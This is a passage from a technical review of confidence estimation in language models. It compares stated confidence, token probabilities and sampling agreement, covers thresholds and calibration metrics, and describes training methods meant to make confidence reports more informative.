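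In runs without reasoning, the label token's probability took a different value for almost every text, but its AUROC was 0.04 lower than that of stated confidence. The best score in these runs came from asking for two guesses, each with its own confidence, and using the higher confidence, which was as clustered as the ordinary stated value. Asking for a second guess also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's AUROC, from 0.691 to 0.710.

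The comparison is imperfect because Merdjanovska and colleagues took the label probabilities from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so the model may have labeled some texts differently. This difference in prompts probably matters less than what the label probability represents. When Qwen3-32B reasoned first, the AUROC of the label token fell almost to chance. The reasoning has usually settled on a label before the model writes it, so the label token may have a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

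Sampling agreement also did badly here, although it had the most resolution in the study of 842 questions. Four samples allow at most four levels of agreement, and a classifier that gives the same wrong label four times gets the top score. On open-ended questions, wrong answers can differ from one another, which makes disagreement a better sign of error. This would fit Xiong and colleagues' earlier result that agreement worked very well for school mathematics and much less well for multiple-choice law questions.

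Ties are also a problem with more capable models. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on difficult questions in medicine, science and other subjects. They note that the share of matching answers cannot rank questions that have the same number of matches. Their alternative uses numerical representations of meaning to measure how close the reasoning text is to each candidate answer shortly before the reasoning ends. They combined this measure with stated confidence and an estimate of whether the right answer was among the candidates.

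The combined score reached a median area under the curve of 0.78 with four samples, compared with 0.71 for plain agreement among eight samples. Stated confidence contributed little to this result. It added information beyond the other two components in only six of 18 open-ended combinations of dataset, answering model and model proposing candidates, while the closeness measure did so in 16.

Token probability separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does when the answer token comes directly after the question. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, two Gemma models and a Qwen model with reasoning switched off. The AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.80 for the probability of the chosen option, and between 0.51 and 0.68 for stated confidence. This advantage disappeared in reasoning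 models, where stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of the seven comparisons that had both scores.

Two studies by Cacioli also suggest that token probabilities discriminate better than stated confidence in small models without reasoning. In the signal-detection study, Cacioli used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and found AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on trivia. In the other study, these three were among seven models whose stated confidence saturated near 100, and none of the seven had an AUROC above 0.683. The studies used different trivia questions and sampling temperatures, but the gap is large.

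### Using the probabilities of the digits

Stated confidence and token probabilities can also be combined. A model that prints "95" has assigned probabilities to other digits as well, and the printed number discards them. Merdjanovska and colleagues proposed calculating the expected value of the number instead:

$$\hat c = 10\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{tens}=d) \;+\; \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d).$$

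Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.70, 8 with probability 0.25 and 7 with probability 0.05. Its expected value is 6.30 + 2.00 + 0.35 = 8.65, which contributes 86.5 to the score. Suppose the units digit is 5 with probability 0.60, 0 with probability 0.30 and 8 with probability 0.10. Its expected value is 3.00 + 0 + 0.80 = 3.8. The score is 90.3, although the model prints 95. For another answer, the model might also print 95 but assign the 9 a probability of 0.95, which would give a higher score. The method therefore breaks ties between answers with the same printed value.

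The formula wrongly treats the two digits as independent. The interface returns probabilities for the units digit only given the tens digit that the model printed, here a 9. If the model had printed an 8, a different units digit might have been most likely. An exact calculation would need a separate run of the model for each possible tens digit.

In the example, the tens digit differs from 9 with probability 0.30, and the average units digit in those cases could be anything from 0 to 9. The exact expected value therefore lies between 89.2 and 91.9. This error is small on the confidence scale, but it could change the order of answers with similar scores.

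The formula also has no term for 100. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the first token of 100 is 1, which the formula counts as ten. If a model puts a probability of 0.8 on 95 and 0.2 on 100, the tens part of the formula gives only 74. A developer has to treat this case separately. If the tokenizer stores every number up to 100 as one token, the developer can average over the numbers themselves, which avoids both problems.

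On the four classification datasets, the method produced far more distinct values. On the search-relevance data, for example, stated confidence had 11 values and the expected-digit score had 2,227. The share of answers on the five most common values fell from 92 to 1 percent on average, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed (0.235 and 0.234).

The extra values helped little with ranking. Suppose a quarter of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer had the same stated confidence, and the new score left the order of the other pairs unchanged. To produce the observed gain of 0.009, it would have to order about 54 percent of the tied pairs correctly, which is barely better than guessing. This is only a rough estimate, because the method also changes the order of some answers that were not tied. The method may still be worth using, since it needs no extra call and the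 finer values give more choice of rejection thresholds.

Averaging four stated confidence values gave an AUROC of 0.678 and requires only the model's text output. Like the expected-digit method, it estimates an expected value. The samples also include variation in the answer itself, which may explain the slightly better result, but averaging took four times as much compute as the expected-digit method.

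### Whether the scores measure the same thing

Both methods assume that the model's probabilities for nearby confidence values are related to whether the answer is right. If stated confidence is a rounded version of the information in the answer's token probabilities, finer digits could recover some of the information lost in rounding. If stated confidence reflects something else, finer digits would measure that other quantity more precisely, and AUROC might hardly change.

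Cacioli tested the connection in the seven small models with saturated confidence. He fitted a linear regression that predicted stated confidence from the average log-probability of the answer, and checked it on answers left out of the fit. The median share of variance explained was 0.06. The mean was −0.60, which says little, because one model with almost constant confidence had a value of −4.61. (The value is negative when the regression predicts worse than simply using the average.)

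The low median is weaker evidence that the two scores are unrelated than it appears, because most of the models gave 87 to 97 percent of their answers a confidence of at least 95, which leaves little variance to explain. Suppose stated confidence depends on token probability alone, with a low value for the 3 percent of answers that have the lowest token probability and 95 for all others. If the token probabilities are evenly spread, a linear regression explains only 9 percent of the variance, even though token probability completely determines stated confidence. With 13 percent of answers at the low value, it explains 34 percent. Cacioli's result therefore provides almost no evidence about the most saturated models, though it does suggest a weak connection in the others.

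*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the average levels of stated confidence and token probability. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were right 16 to 29 percent of the time. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probability. On four easier datasets, the difference in ECE was usually small, and either score could have the lower ECE. This pattern would occur if the models stated nearly the same high confidence regardless of difficulty. It shows that stated confidence responds too little to the difficulty of a dataset, but two scores could differ in average level and still rank every answer identically.

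Token probability also depends on how researchers define it. They can use the raw probability of the chosen letter or divide it by the total probability of all valid letters, which excludes other continuations such as "The". Karmakar and Chatterjee found that switching between these definitions changed ECE by 0.15 on average. In the most extreme case, ECE fell from 0.891 to 0.066. The choice of definition can therefore make token probability look much better or worse calibrated, even when the model and its answers stay the same.

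Experiments that let a model decline to answer provide more direct evidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 four-option questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. They recorded the probability of the chosen option and, in a separate call, asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer using one of ten classes. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option that let the model abstain. The two confidence scores correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped to predict abstention when the other was already known. Stated confidence helped in all four models, even though it was worse than token probability at predicting whether the answer was right.

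The researchers also found a direction in Gemma's activations that distinguished high from low confidence, as measured by token probabilities, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations while the model answered. Abstention varied from 66.5 percent with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0 percent with the strongest push toward high confidence. The accuracy of the answers Gemma did give changed much less, from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. The experiment shows that an internal state related to confidence influences whether Gemma answers, but not that this state accurately reflects whether its answers are correct.

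In his later study, Kumaran asked whether stated confidence predicts a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, and the prompt did not mention that a decision would follow. The model was then shown its own answer and either committed to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or output "I don't know". For each confidence score, he calculated one AUROC for separating right from wrong answers and another for separating commitments from abstentions.

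Stated confidence on a ten-class scale had a higher AUROC for the decision than for correctness in all eight model-dataset combinations without reasoning, by 0.05 to 0.26. For token probability, the median difference was only 0.02. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in 15 of 16 combinations with reasoning models, on questions ranging from facts to expert-level problems.

Kumaran points out that the difference alone does not show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. A model might estimate its chance of being right, state that estimate, and commit whenever it is high enough. The estimate would then predict the decision better than it predicted correctness, because the decision is based on it. To test this, he removed the part of stated confidence that a linear regression could predict from token probability and examined the remainder. In the eight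 combinations without reasoning, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness. He concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit, separate from the evidence for the answer.

Clustering weakens this test because a linear regression cannot fully remove a stepped relationship. Suppose a model's token probabilities are calibrated and evenly spread from 0 to 1. It states 60 for the lowest twentieth of its answers and 95 for the rest, and commits exactly when it states 95. Its stated confidence is then only a coarse version of its token probability. Yet the remainder after regressing stated confidence on token probability predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and has an AUROC of 0.26 for correctness. The AUROC for correctness is low because, among the answers tied at 95, the regression subtracts the most from those with the highest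 token probability, which are right most often.

The imaginary model's two scores also have a correlation of 0.38, within the range from the March study. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.55 for stated confidence and 0.83 for token probability. Collapse of a single signal could thus produce much of the observed pattern. A better test would compare answers with nearly the same token probability. If stated confidence still predicted the decision among those answers, coarseness could not be the reason.

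Other evidence suggests that the scores differ in more than coarseness. In Gemma 4, Kumaran found that adding an activation direction specific to stated confidence shifted the model's later decisions. In the classification experiment, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the label's token probability, especially after reasoning. Merging levels can raise AUROC only if some of them were in the wrong order, so rounding is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.13. The stated value probably draws on information in the reasoning that the probability of the final label no longer reflects.

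Internal activations can also partly show whether models have more information about their mistakes than their stated confidence reflects. Kumaran and colleagues examined Gemma 3's activations just before it answered. A linear readout explained 39 percent of the variance in stated confidence and 58 percent in token probability, including much of the variance in each score that the other did not explain. The activations therefore contained more information about the model's confidence than either score alone. But they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token probability. In Gemma 4, activations after the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66, about the same as all the confidence scores combined, and predicted the later decision to commit with an AUROC of 0.94.

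For these models, on these questions, a more faithful report of the internal state would probably improve predictions of the model's behavior more than predictions of its correctness. This does not set a firm upper limit, because a simple readout can miss information that a more complicated one would find, but it offers one explanation for why thousands of extra values in the expected-digit score raised AUROC so little. Calculating that score in the abstention experiment would test the explanation. If it is right, the finer values should improve predictions of abstention more than predictions of correctness.

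### Which models return the probabilities

The expected-digit method needs the probabilities of the alternative digits as well as the printed one. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can obtain these probabilities, but the interfaces of many closed models no longer return them.

OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support that setting, so the method cannot work with them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it, so a developer could let one of them reason about the answer and then switch reasoning off for the confidence question. It is unclear how well this would work, because Merdjanovska and colleagues report results for the expected-digit score only without reasoning.

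Google announced in July 2025 that its Vertex AI platform would return probabilities for the chosen token and its leading alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). The newer Gemini 3.X models no longer return them, according to the reply to J_Kvt. Amazon's Bedrock service does not return them for Claude models either.

Several stated confidence values can still be averaged for all of these models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, averaging four values raised AUROC from 0.691 to 0.705 but cost about four times as much as asking once. Asking once for two guesses gave 0.710 and cost much less than averaging.

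## What coarse scores do to thresholds and to evaluation

Turning Qwen3-32B's dozen stated confidence values into thousands barely changed how well they ranked its answers, but it allowed more possible thresholds. This can help in selective prediction, where a developer often looks for the threshold that meets a target, such as 98 percent accuracy, while rejecting the fewest answers.

### Levels and thresholds

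Answers with the same stated confidence pass or fail a threshold together, so a score with $k$ levels gives at most $k$ different sets of accepted answers. One of these sets contains every answer, so only $k-1$ thresholds reject anything. Muschelli (2019) counts the thresholds of a categorical score the same way in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*.

Merdjanovska and colleagues show the effect with Qwen3-32B, which labeled film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The model used eight confidence values between 0.6 and 0.98 and gave 0.95 to more than half of the sentences. The first three rows of the table are their results, and the last is calculated from their counts.

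| Rule | Rejected | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, lower threshold | 23.6% | 97.9% |
| Stated confidence, next threshold up | 39.7% | 98.7% |
| Expected-digit score | 28.1% | at least 98% |
| Stated confidence, with some ties rejected at random | 26.4% | 98.0% on average |

A developer who requires 98 percent has to reject 39.7 percent of the sentences, because stated confidence has no intermediate threshold. The expected-digit score, which averages the digits weighted by their probabilities, has one and saves 11.6 percent of the data.

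The 98 percent target lies just above the accuracy reached at the lower threshold, which makes the jump look worse. The lower threshold rejects 205 of about 869 sentences and leaves 14 mistakes among the other 664, one too many to meet the target. The next threshold rejects another 140 sentences, all with the same stated confidence, and Qwen had labeled 133 of them correctly.

A finer score is also not the only way to split those 140 sentences. The developer could accept $m$ of them, chosen at random. About 5 percent of these would be wrong, in addition to the 7 mistakes among the 524 sentences with higher confidence, so the target requires

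$$\frac{7+0.05\,m}{524+m}\le 0.02 .$$

This holds up to $m=116$, which means rejecting 229 sentences (26.4 percent), 15 fewer than the expected-digit score rejects. That difference could be chance, but nothing in the example suggests that the extra digits identified the mistakes within the tied group, and their only advantage here was that they divided it.

Random rejection treats identical cases differently for no reason, which may be unacceptable in medicine or public services, and it meets the target only on average.

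When the goal is to guarantee an error rate on future sentences, the number of labeled examples is more restrictive than the spacing of the thresholds. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) accepts a threshold for an image classifier only if an upper confidence limit on its error rate is within the target. On SST-2, the 95 percent upper limit for a single threshold is 3.3 percent with 14 mistakes in 664 and 2.5 percent with 7 in 524, so neither would qualify for a 2 percent target. Gogulapati tried at most 21 thresholds for each score, although the scores were continuous. With 250 labeled images, two of the five scores had no threshold that met even a 5 percent target.

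### Ten queries instead of one

In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng compared seven ways to build a confidence score. They used nine models and three sets of yes-or-no tasks: questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about biomedical research (PubMedQA) and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They excluded two model–dataset pairs with unreadable output, which left 25.

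The simplest score was a single stated confidence, and the others required several calls. The researchers asked each model either ten sub-questions about a case or ten paraphrases of the original question, then combined the ten replies by a plain average or by logistic regression, which learns a weight for each reply from labeled examples. They also recalibrated the weighted sub-question score and, as an upper bound, picked the best three sub-questions in hindsight.

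Stated confidence $c$ refers to the label the model chose, so Sun and colleagues first converted it to a probability $s$ that the correct label is "yes":

$$s=\begin{cases}c & \text{if the model answers yes}\\ 1-c & \text{if it answers no.}\end{cases}$$

A "no" with a confidence $c$ of 95 percent becomes a probability $s$ of 5 percent for "yes". The rule for accepting an answer then uses the larger of $s$ and $1-s$, which is 95 percent again. The conversion therefore helps to rank cases from likely "no" to likely "yes", but it doesn't change the threshold rule when $c$ is at least 0.5, which is true in more than 97 percent of cases.

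Stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 acceptance levels, with a median of 6. In the median pair, 58 percent of cases shared one level. The recalibrated combination of ten sub-questions had a median of 228 levels and a maximum of 282, and its largest tie covered 3 percent of cases. The test sets had about 270 to 300 cases, so 282 levels is nearly one per case, which random numbers would also produce.

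The researchers measured ranking by PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of cases above a cutoff that are truly "yes", and recall is the share of all true "yes" cases that lie above it. A score without information should have an area equal to the share of positives, $\pi$, so they rescaled it:

$$\text{normalized PR-AUC}=\frac{\text{PR-AUC}-\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

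This measure is meant to give 0 for a random score and 1 for a perfect one. Stated confidence averaged 0.80, and the researchers conclude that it ranks cases surprisingly well.

That figure is weak evidence of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because most of it can come from the predicted labels. Suppose 64 percent of cases are positive and a model gets 90 percent of each class right, always with the same confidence. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.5, but its normalized PR-AUC is still 0.75 because most of the cases it labels "yes" are positive.

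The reported values also appear to be inflated. GPT-5-nano had a single acceptance level on all three datasets, and its accuracy suggests it gave the same answer every time. Its normalized PR-AUC should be 0, but the reported areas of 0.812, 0.830 and 0.811 all normalize to about 0.50. A straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to the share of positives at full recall gives exactly these areas. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) identifies both the straight line and the forced starting point as errors. In its evaluation of a cell classifier with only two score values, ten software tools gave six different areas, from 0.416 to 0.684.

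Combining ten queries takes ten calls per case instead of one and did not reliably improve ranking. Weighted sub-questions had a higher PR-AUC than stated confidence in 4 of the 25 pairs, and weighted paraphrases did in 9. Sun and colleagues found that weaker models gained more. The clearest case was Llama-3.1-8B on MNLI, where paraphrases raised PR-AUC from 0.799 to 0.952. The regression may help a weak model by correcting a consistent bias, such as answering "yes" too often, that can't be detected from a single reply.

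The researchers suggest that, for strong models, the learned weights disturb an order that was already good. Both patterns are narrower in the full results than this summary implies. Apart from GPT-5-nano, nine pairs had an accuracy below 85 percent. Paraphrases helped in three of these, all on MNLI, and hurt slightly in the other six. In the eight pairs with an accuracy of at least 90 percent, weighted paraphrases changed PR-AUC by +0.004 on average and weighted sub-questions by −0.078. Most of that loss came from GPT-4.1-mini on two datasets. The harm to strong models seems to come mainly from poorly chosen sub-questions, which the researchers wrote by hand, and less from asking several times.

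Two simpler ways of getting more confidence levels had mixed results. One of them, asking for three decimals, lowered PR-AUC in all six pairs tested, in one case from 0.936 to 0.580. Meaningless extra digits would only break ties at random, so a fall this large suggests that the new prompt also changed the answers or how the model used the scale.

The other method was to stretch token probabilities, which two of the models returned. Between 65 and 94 percent of these probabilities were above 0.99, and the researchers' thresholds were about 0.005 apart, so most cases fell between the same two thresholds. Recalibration spread the values out. At 5 percent error, GPT-4o-mini could then keep between 63 and 75 percent of its answers, up from at most 5 percent. Recalibration did not change the order of the cases, so it would not have helped a developer who could set a threshold such as 0.9973 on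 the original probabilities.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

Burleigh used the 2,100 grading decisions from Khan Academy to simulate a system in which a small model grades first and a larger model from the same company regrades every decision whose confidence falls below a threshold. He measured agreement with the expert majority by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For each pair of models, he chose the cheapest threshold with a kappa within 0.02 of the larger model's, or the threshold with the highest kappa if none came that close.

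| Small and large model | Threshold | Passed on | Kappa, small alone | Kappa, combined | Kappa, large alone | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 77 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 80 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 99 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

The savings are relative to using the large model for everything. Burleigh chose the thresholds on the same decisions he used to evaluate them, but cross-validation changed kappa by less than 0.005.

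He concludes that the quality of the confidence score is the limiting factor, because Flash-Lite, which used three values near the top of the scale, was the only small model that could not get within 0.02. Those few values were still quite useful. Passing 13 percent of decisions to the large Gemini model closed 61 percent of the gap between it and Flash-Lite, while passing a random 13 percent would have closed roughly 13 percent. Haiku's threshold closed 53 percent of its gap, and Flash-Lite gained slightly more kappa per decision passed on than Haiku did.

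No threshold Burleigh tested could filter out more of Flash-Lite's decisions, because the other 87 percent had scores of 99 or 100. His highest threshold was 99, so he did not test accepting only the 100s.

GPT-5.4-nano had the most confidence levels but had to hand off nearly half of its decisions. Burleigh attributes this to underconfidence, but nano's weaker discrimination and larger gap to its partner are more likely causes. Underconfidence cannot be the whole reason, because he chose each threshold by its results, and a model whose scores are all lower needs only a lower threshold.

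### Ties in accuracy–rejection curves

Researchers who compare confidence scores over all thresholds have to decide how to handle the gaps between the thresholds a score can reach. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) plots the accuracy of the accepted cases against the share rejected. A larger area under this curve is better. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1.0, where every case is rejected.

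Linear interpolation joins neighboring points with straight lines. Stepwise interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next threshold. Merdjanovska and colleagues computed both for five scores from Qwen3-32B, averaged over their four datasets. The last row of the table shows the result for a constant score, calculated from an average accuracy of about 65 percent.

| Score | Area, linear | Area, stepwise |
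|---|---|---|
| Agreement of four answers | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence, with two guesses requested | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average of four stated values | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Probability of the label token | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.826 | 0.652 |

Sampling agreement falls from first to last, as it also did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the four scores available for that model. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation over linear interpolation. The constant score supports their objection to linear interpolation, which ranks it above all five real scores even though it contains no information.

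The case against linear interpolation is weaker between two real thresholds. In the first section's example of 100 answers, the model states a confidence of 95 for 80 answers, of which 68 are right, and 60 for the other 20, of which 12 are right. Suppose a developer wants to keep 90 answers, so keeps all the 95s and picks 10 of the 60s at random. On average, 68 + 6 = 74 of the 90 are right, or 82.2 percent. Linear interpolation gives 82.5 percent and the step gives 80. Random tie-breaking is therefore close to linear interpolation here, and the step understates the accuracy the developer can achieve.

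The final segment is different because no rule based on this score can achieve the accuracy on the straight line. If the developer keeps only 40 answers, all of them come from the 95s, and random selection leaves their expected accuracy at 85 percent, while the line gives 92.5 percent. Expected accuracy stays at 85 percent down to the last accepted answer, but the line keeps climbing towards 100. That end point is arbitrary because accuracy is undefined when no answers remain, which is why Gogulapati leaves it undefined.

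In this segment, the line adds an area equal to half the share of all answers that are both wrong and at the top confidence value. Linear interpolation therefore overstates a score's performance more when the model makes more mistakes at top confidence. For sampling agreement, the total difference is 0.125. If most of this comes from the last segment, Qwen gave the same wrong label four times for up to a quarter of the texts.

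The next table applies the three methods to some of the confidence labels from the first section.

| Stated confidence | Stepwise | Random tie-breaking | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 80 answers, 60% on 20 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.905 |
| 80% on every answer | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 99% on every right answer, 98% on every wrong one | 0.960 | 0.979 | 0.980 |

The right method depends on whether the developer can reject tied answers at random. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under the related curve of error against share accepted as the expected error when that share is picked at random. A developer who must treat tied answers alike cannot reach most shares, so steps describe that situation. If random rejection is possible, the developer should use the expected accuracy, as Gogulapati does when computing his areas. Merdjanovska and colleagues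 say that software that breaks ties at random approximates linear interpolation, but this is true only before the final segment.

The choice also affects how good the expected-digit score looks. Its stepwise area was 0.736, compared with 0.713 for stated confidence. Part of that gain comes from the stepwise method, which penalizes ties more than random tie-breaking would. Merdjanovska and colleagues also asked Qwen for confidence from 0 to 9, which raised the share of answers on the five most common values from 92 to 99 percent. The stepwise area was 0.716, so the shorter scale did not measurably worsen discrimination.

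AUROC needs no such choice because it gives ties half credit, which is what random tie-breaking would earn on average. Giving ties no credit would reduce the AUROC of the hundred answers from 0.625 to 0.34, well below chance. Another option is to plot the share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong, called "generalized risk" in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). Random tie-breaking produces straight lines on this curve, and the curve ends at zero when the rule accepts nothing.

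### ECE when most bins are empty

Clustering also makes expected calibration error (ECE) depend on where the bins begin and end. Empty bins contribute nothing to ECE, and a few large groups of answers determine the result. The bin edges decide whether two of these groups share a bin. If one group is overconfident and the other underconfident, their errors cancel when they do.

Suppose a model states 100 percent confidence for 50 answers and gets 48 right, and states 90 percent for another 50 and gets 47 right. Its confidence is 4 points too high in the first group and 4 points too low in the second. With ten equal-width bins, 90 lies on an edge. If the software puts it in the top bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 95 percent and ECE is 0. If the software puts it in the bin below, ECE is 0.04.

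For GPT-5.2 on MMLU with the 0–100 scale, Dai and Wang measured an ECE of 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. They give the difference between 10 and 20 bins as about 13 percent, but these figures differ by 24 percent. An increase is expected because going from 10 to 20 bins splits each bin in two, which can only remove cancellation. The three scales they compared this way (0–20, 0–50 and 0–100) ranked in the same order at every bin count.

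Bins with equal numbers of answers do not fully solve the problem. GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of 95 for 41 percent of the MMLU questions, enough to fill about four of ten such bins, and the score doesn't determine which of the tied answers go into which bin. With so few common values, it is simpler to give each its own bin, pool the rare values, and report each bin's accuracy and number of answers.

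## Whether training can restore fine-grained confidence

Training can change the confidence a model states, which is all a threshold can use. "Restoring" fine-grained confidence could mean that the model states more distinct values, that its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, or that either improvement holds on tasks unlike those in its training data. Either of the first two can happen without the other, and neither necessarily carries over to new tasks.

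### A loss that accounts for distance

The usual loss in supervised training depends only on the probability of the target token. If the target is 90, probability placed on 80 is no better than probability placed on 10. In *LoVeC* (2025), a study of confidence in long texts, supervised training with this loss produced models whose most probable score was plausible but whose lower-ranked scores were in no sensible order. A model could rank 10 first and still rank 0 highly. Models trained by reinforcement learning ranked the scores more sensibly.

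Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used a supervised loss that takes distance into account. The model answers a question and then states a confidence from 0 to $N$. Let $q_i$ be the probability it gives to the number $i$, which stands for a confidence of $c_i=i/N$, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

$$L=\sum_i q_i\,(c_i-y)^2 .$$

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its confidence at random from those probabilities. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected loss is

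$$p(1-p)+\sum_i q_i\,(c_i-p)^2 .$$

The first term does not depend on the stated confidence. The second is a weighted average of squared distances from $p$, so it is smallest when the model always states the available number nearest to $p$. Suppose $p$ is 0.7. A model that states 50 half the time and 90 half the time has the right average, but its expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.21 for a model that always states 70.

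This minimum applies to one question at a time. A model could state a single number with near certainty on each question and still use many numbers across a dataset. If it cannot tell the questions apart, though, it minimizes the loss by stating its average accuracy every time. The loss therefore encourages the model to use whatever information it has but does not guarantee any discrimination.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from more than one document. They needed only one answer per question, marked right or wrong. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and on four datasets that the models had not trained on, covering mathematics, trivia, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions.

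| Model | AUROC on HotpotQA | Average AUROC on the other four | Average ECE on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.568 → 0.658 | 0.277 → 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.598 → 0.678 | 0.378 → 0.287 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.522 → 0.654 | 0.439 → 0.188 |

Both discrimination and calibration improved. Training also changed some answers (Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 36.2 to 33.2 percent), so small differences in AUROC warrant some caution.

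Li and colleagues do not report how many values the models used after training. Ministral improved most and was trained on a 0–9 scale, so a large gain did not require a fine scale. Llama did slightly better on HotpotQA after training with 0–100 than with 0–9 (AUROC 0.738 versus 0.725).

Two further comparisons suggest that much of the useful information was already in Llama before training. In the first, the researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its final internal state. The classifier had an average AUROC of 0.656, compared with 0.592 for the original stated confidence and 0.674 for ConfTuner, so it achieved more than three quarters of ConfTuner's gain. In the second, they asked the original model whether its answer was true and used the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. This method reached an AUROC of 0.669 without any training,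 although its ECE was 0.343.

This model's original stated confidence left out information that could help separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and training brought much of that information into the output. But some of what the model learned may have been general knowledge about which questions are hard. A Llama model trained with ConfTuner predicted whether GPT-4o's answers were right with an average AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, even though Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal state.

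### Yes-or-no reports and hedging phrases

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to report just two levels of confidence. A model answers a trivia question, and in a separate conversation it replies "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it knows the answer. It earns one point for a right answer and one for a correct report. If its chance of being right is $p$, replying "Yes" earns $2p$ points on average and "No" earns 1, so "Yes" is the better reply whenever $p$ is above one half.

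The researchers used an evolution strategy instead of the usual gradient training. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the original model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best.

They also measured confidence on a continuous scale, dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". After training, AUROC was about 0.75 for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The 3-billion model had started at 0.60. The scores had become better at separating correct from incorrect answers, while also moving towards 0 and 1.

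Someone who saw only the words "Yes" and "No" would have lost fairly little discrimination. The rates that Park and colleagues report imply an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.70 for these two-level reports, so the underlying probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08.

Models can also learn to use a longer list of phrases. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question and measured how much the answers agreed. They then added one of nine levels of hedging to each answer, from "impossible" to "certain", and fine-tuned the model on these answers. Their score compares the strength of a model's wording with its sampling agreement, and gives equal weight to each range of agreement. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

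OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 with an ordinary prompt and 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. After training it scored 0.78, with 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. The model had learned to vary its wording with how much its sampled answers agreed, without needing ten samples each time. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so matching wording to agreement is different from sorting right answers from wrong ones. Eikema and colleagues aimed to make the wording match the model's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were correct.

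### Rewards for stated confidence

Reinforcement learning lets a model generate its own answers and makes the outputs that receive high rewards more likely. Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence they state. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to this reward. Their method, RLCR, uses

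$$R=z-(c-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p^2-(c-p)^2$. The best confidence is therefore $c=p$. With that confidence the reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

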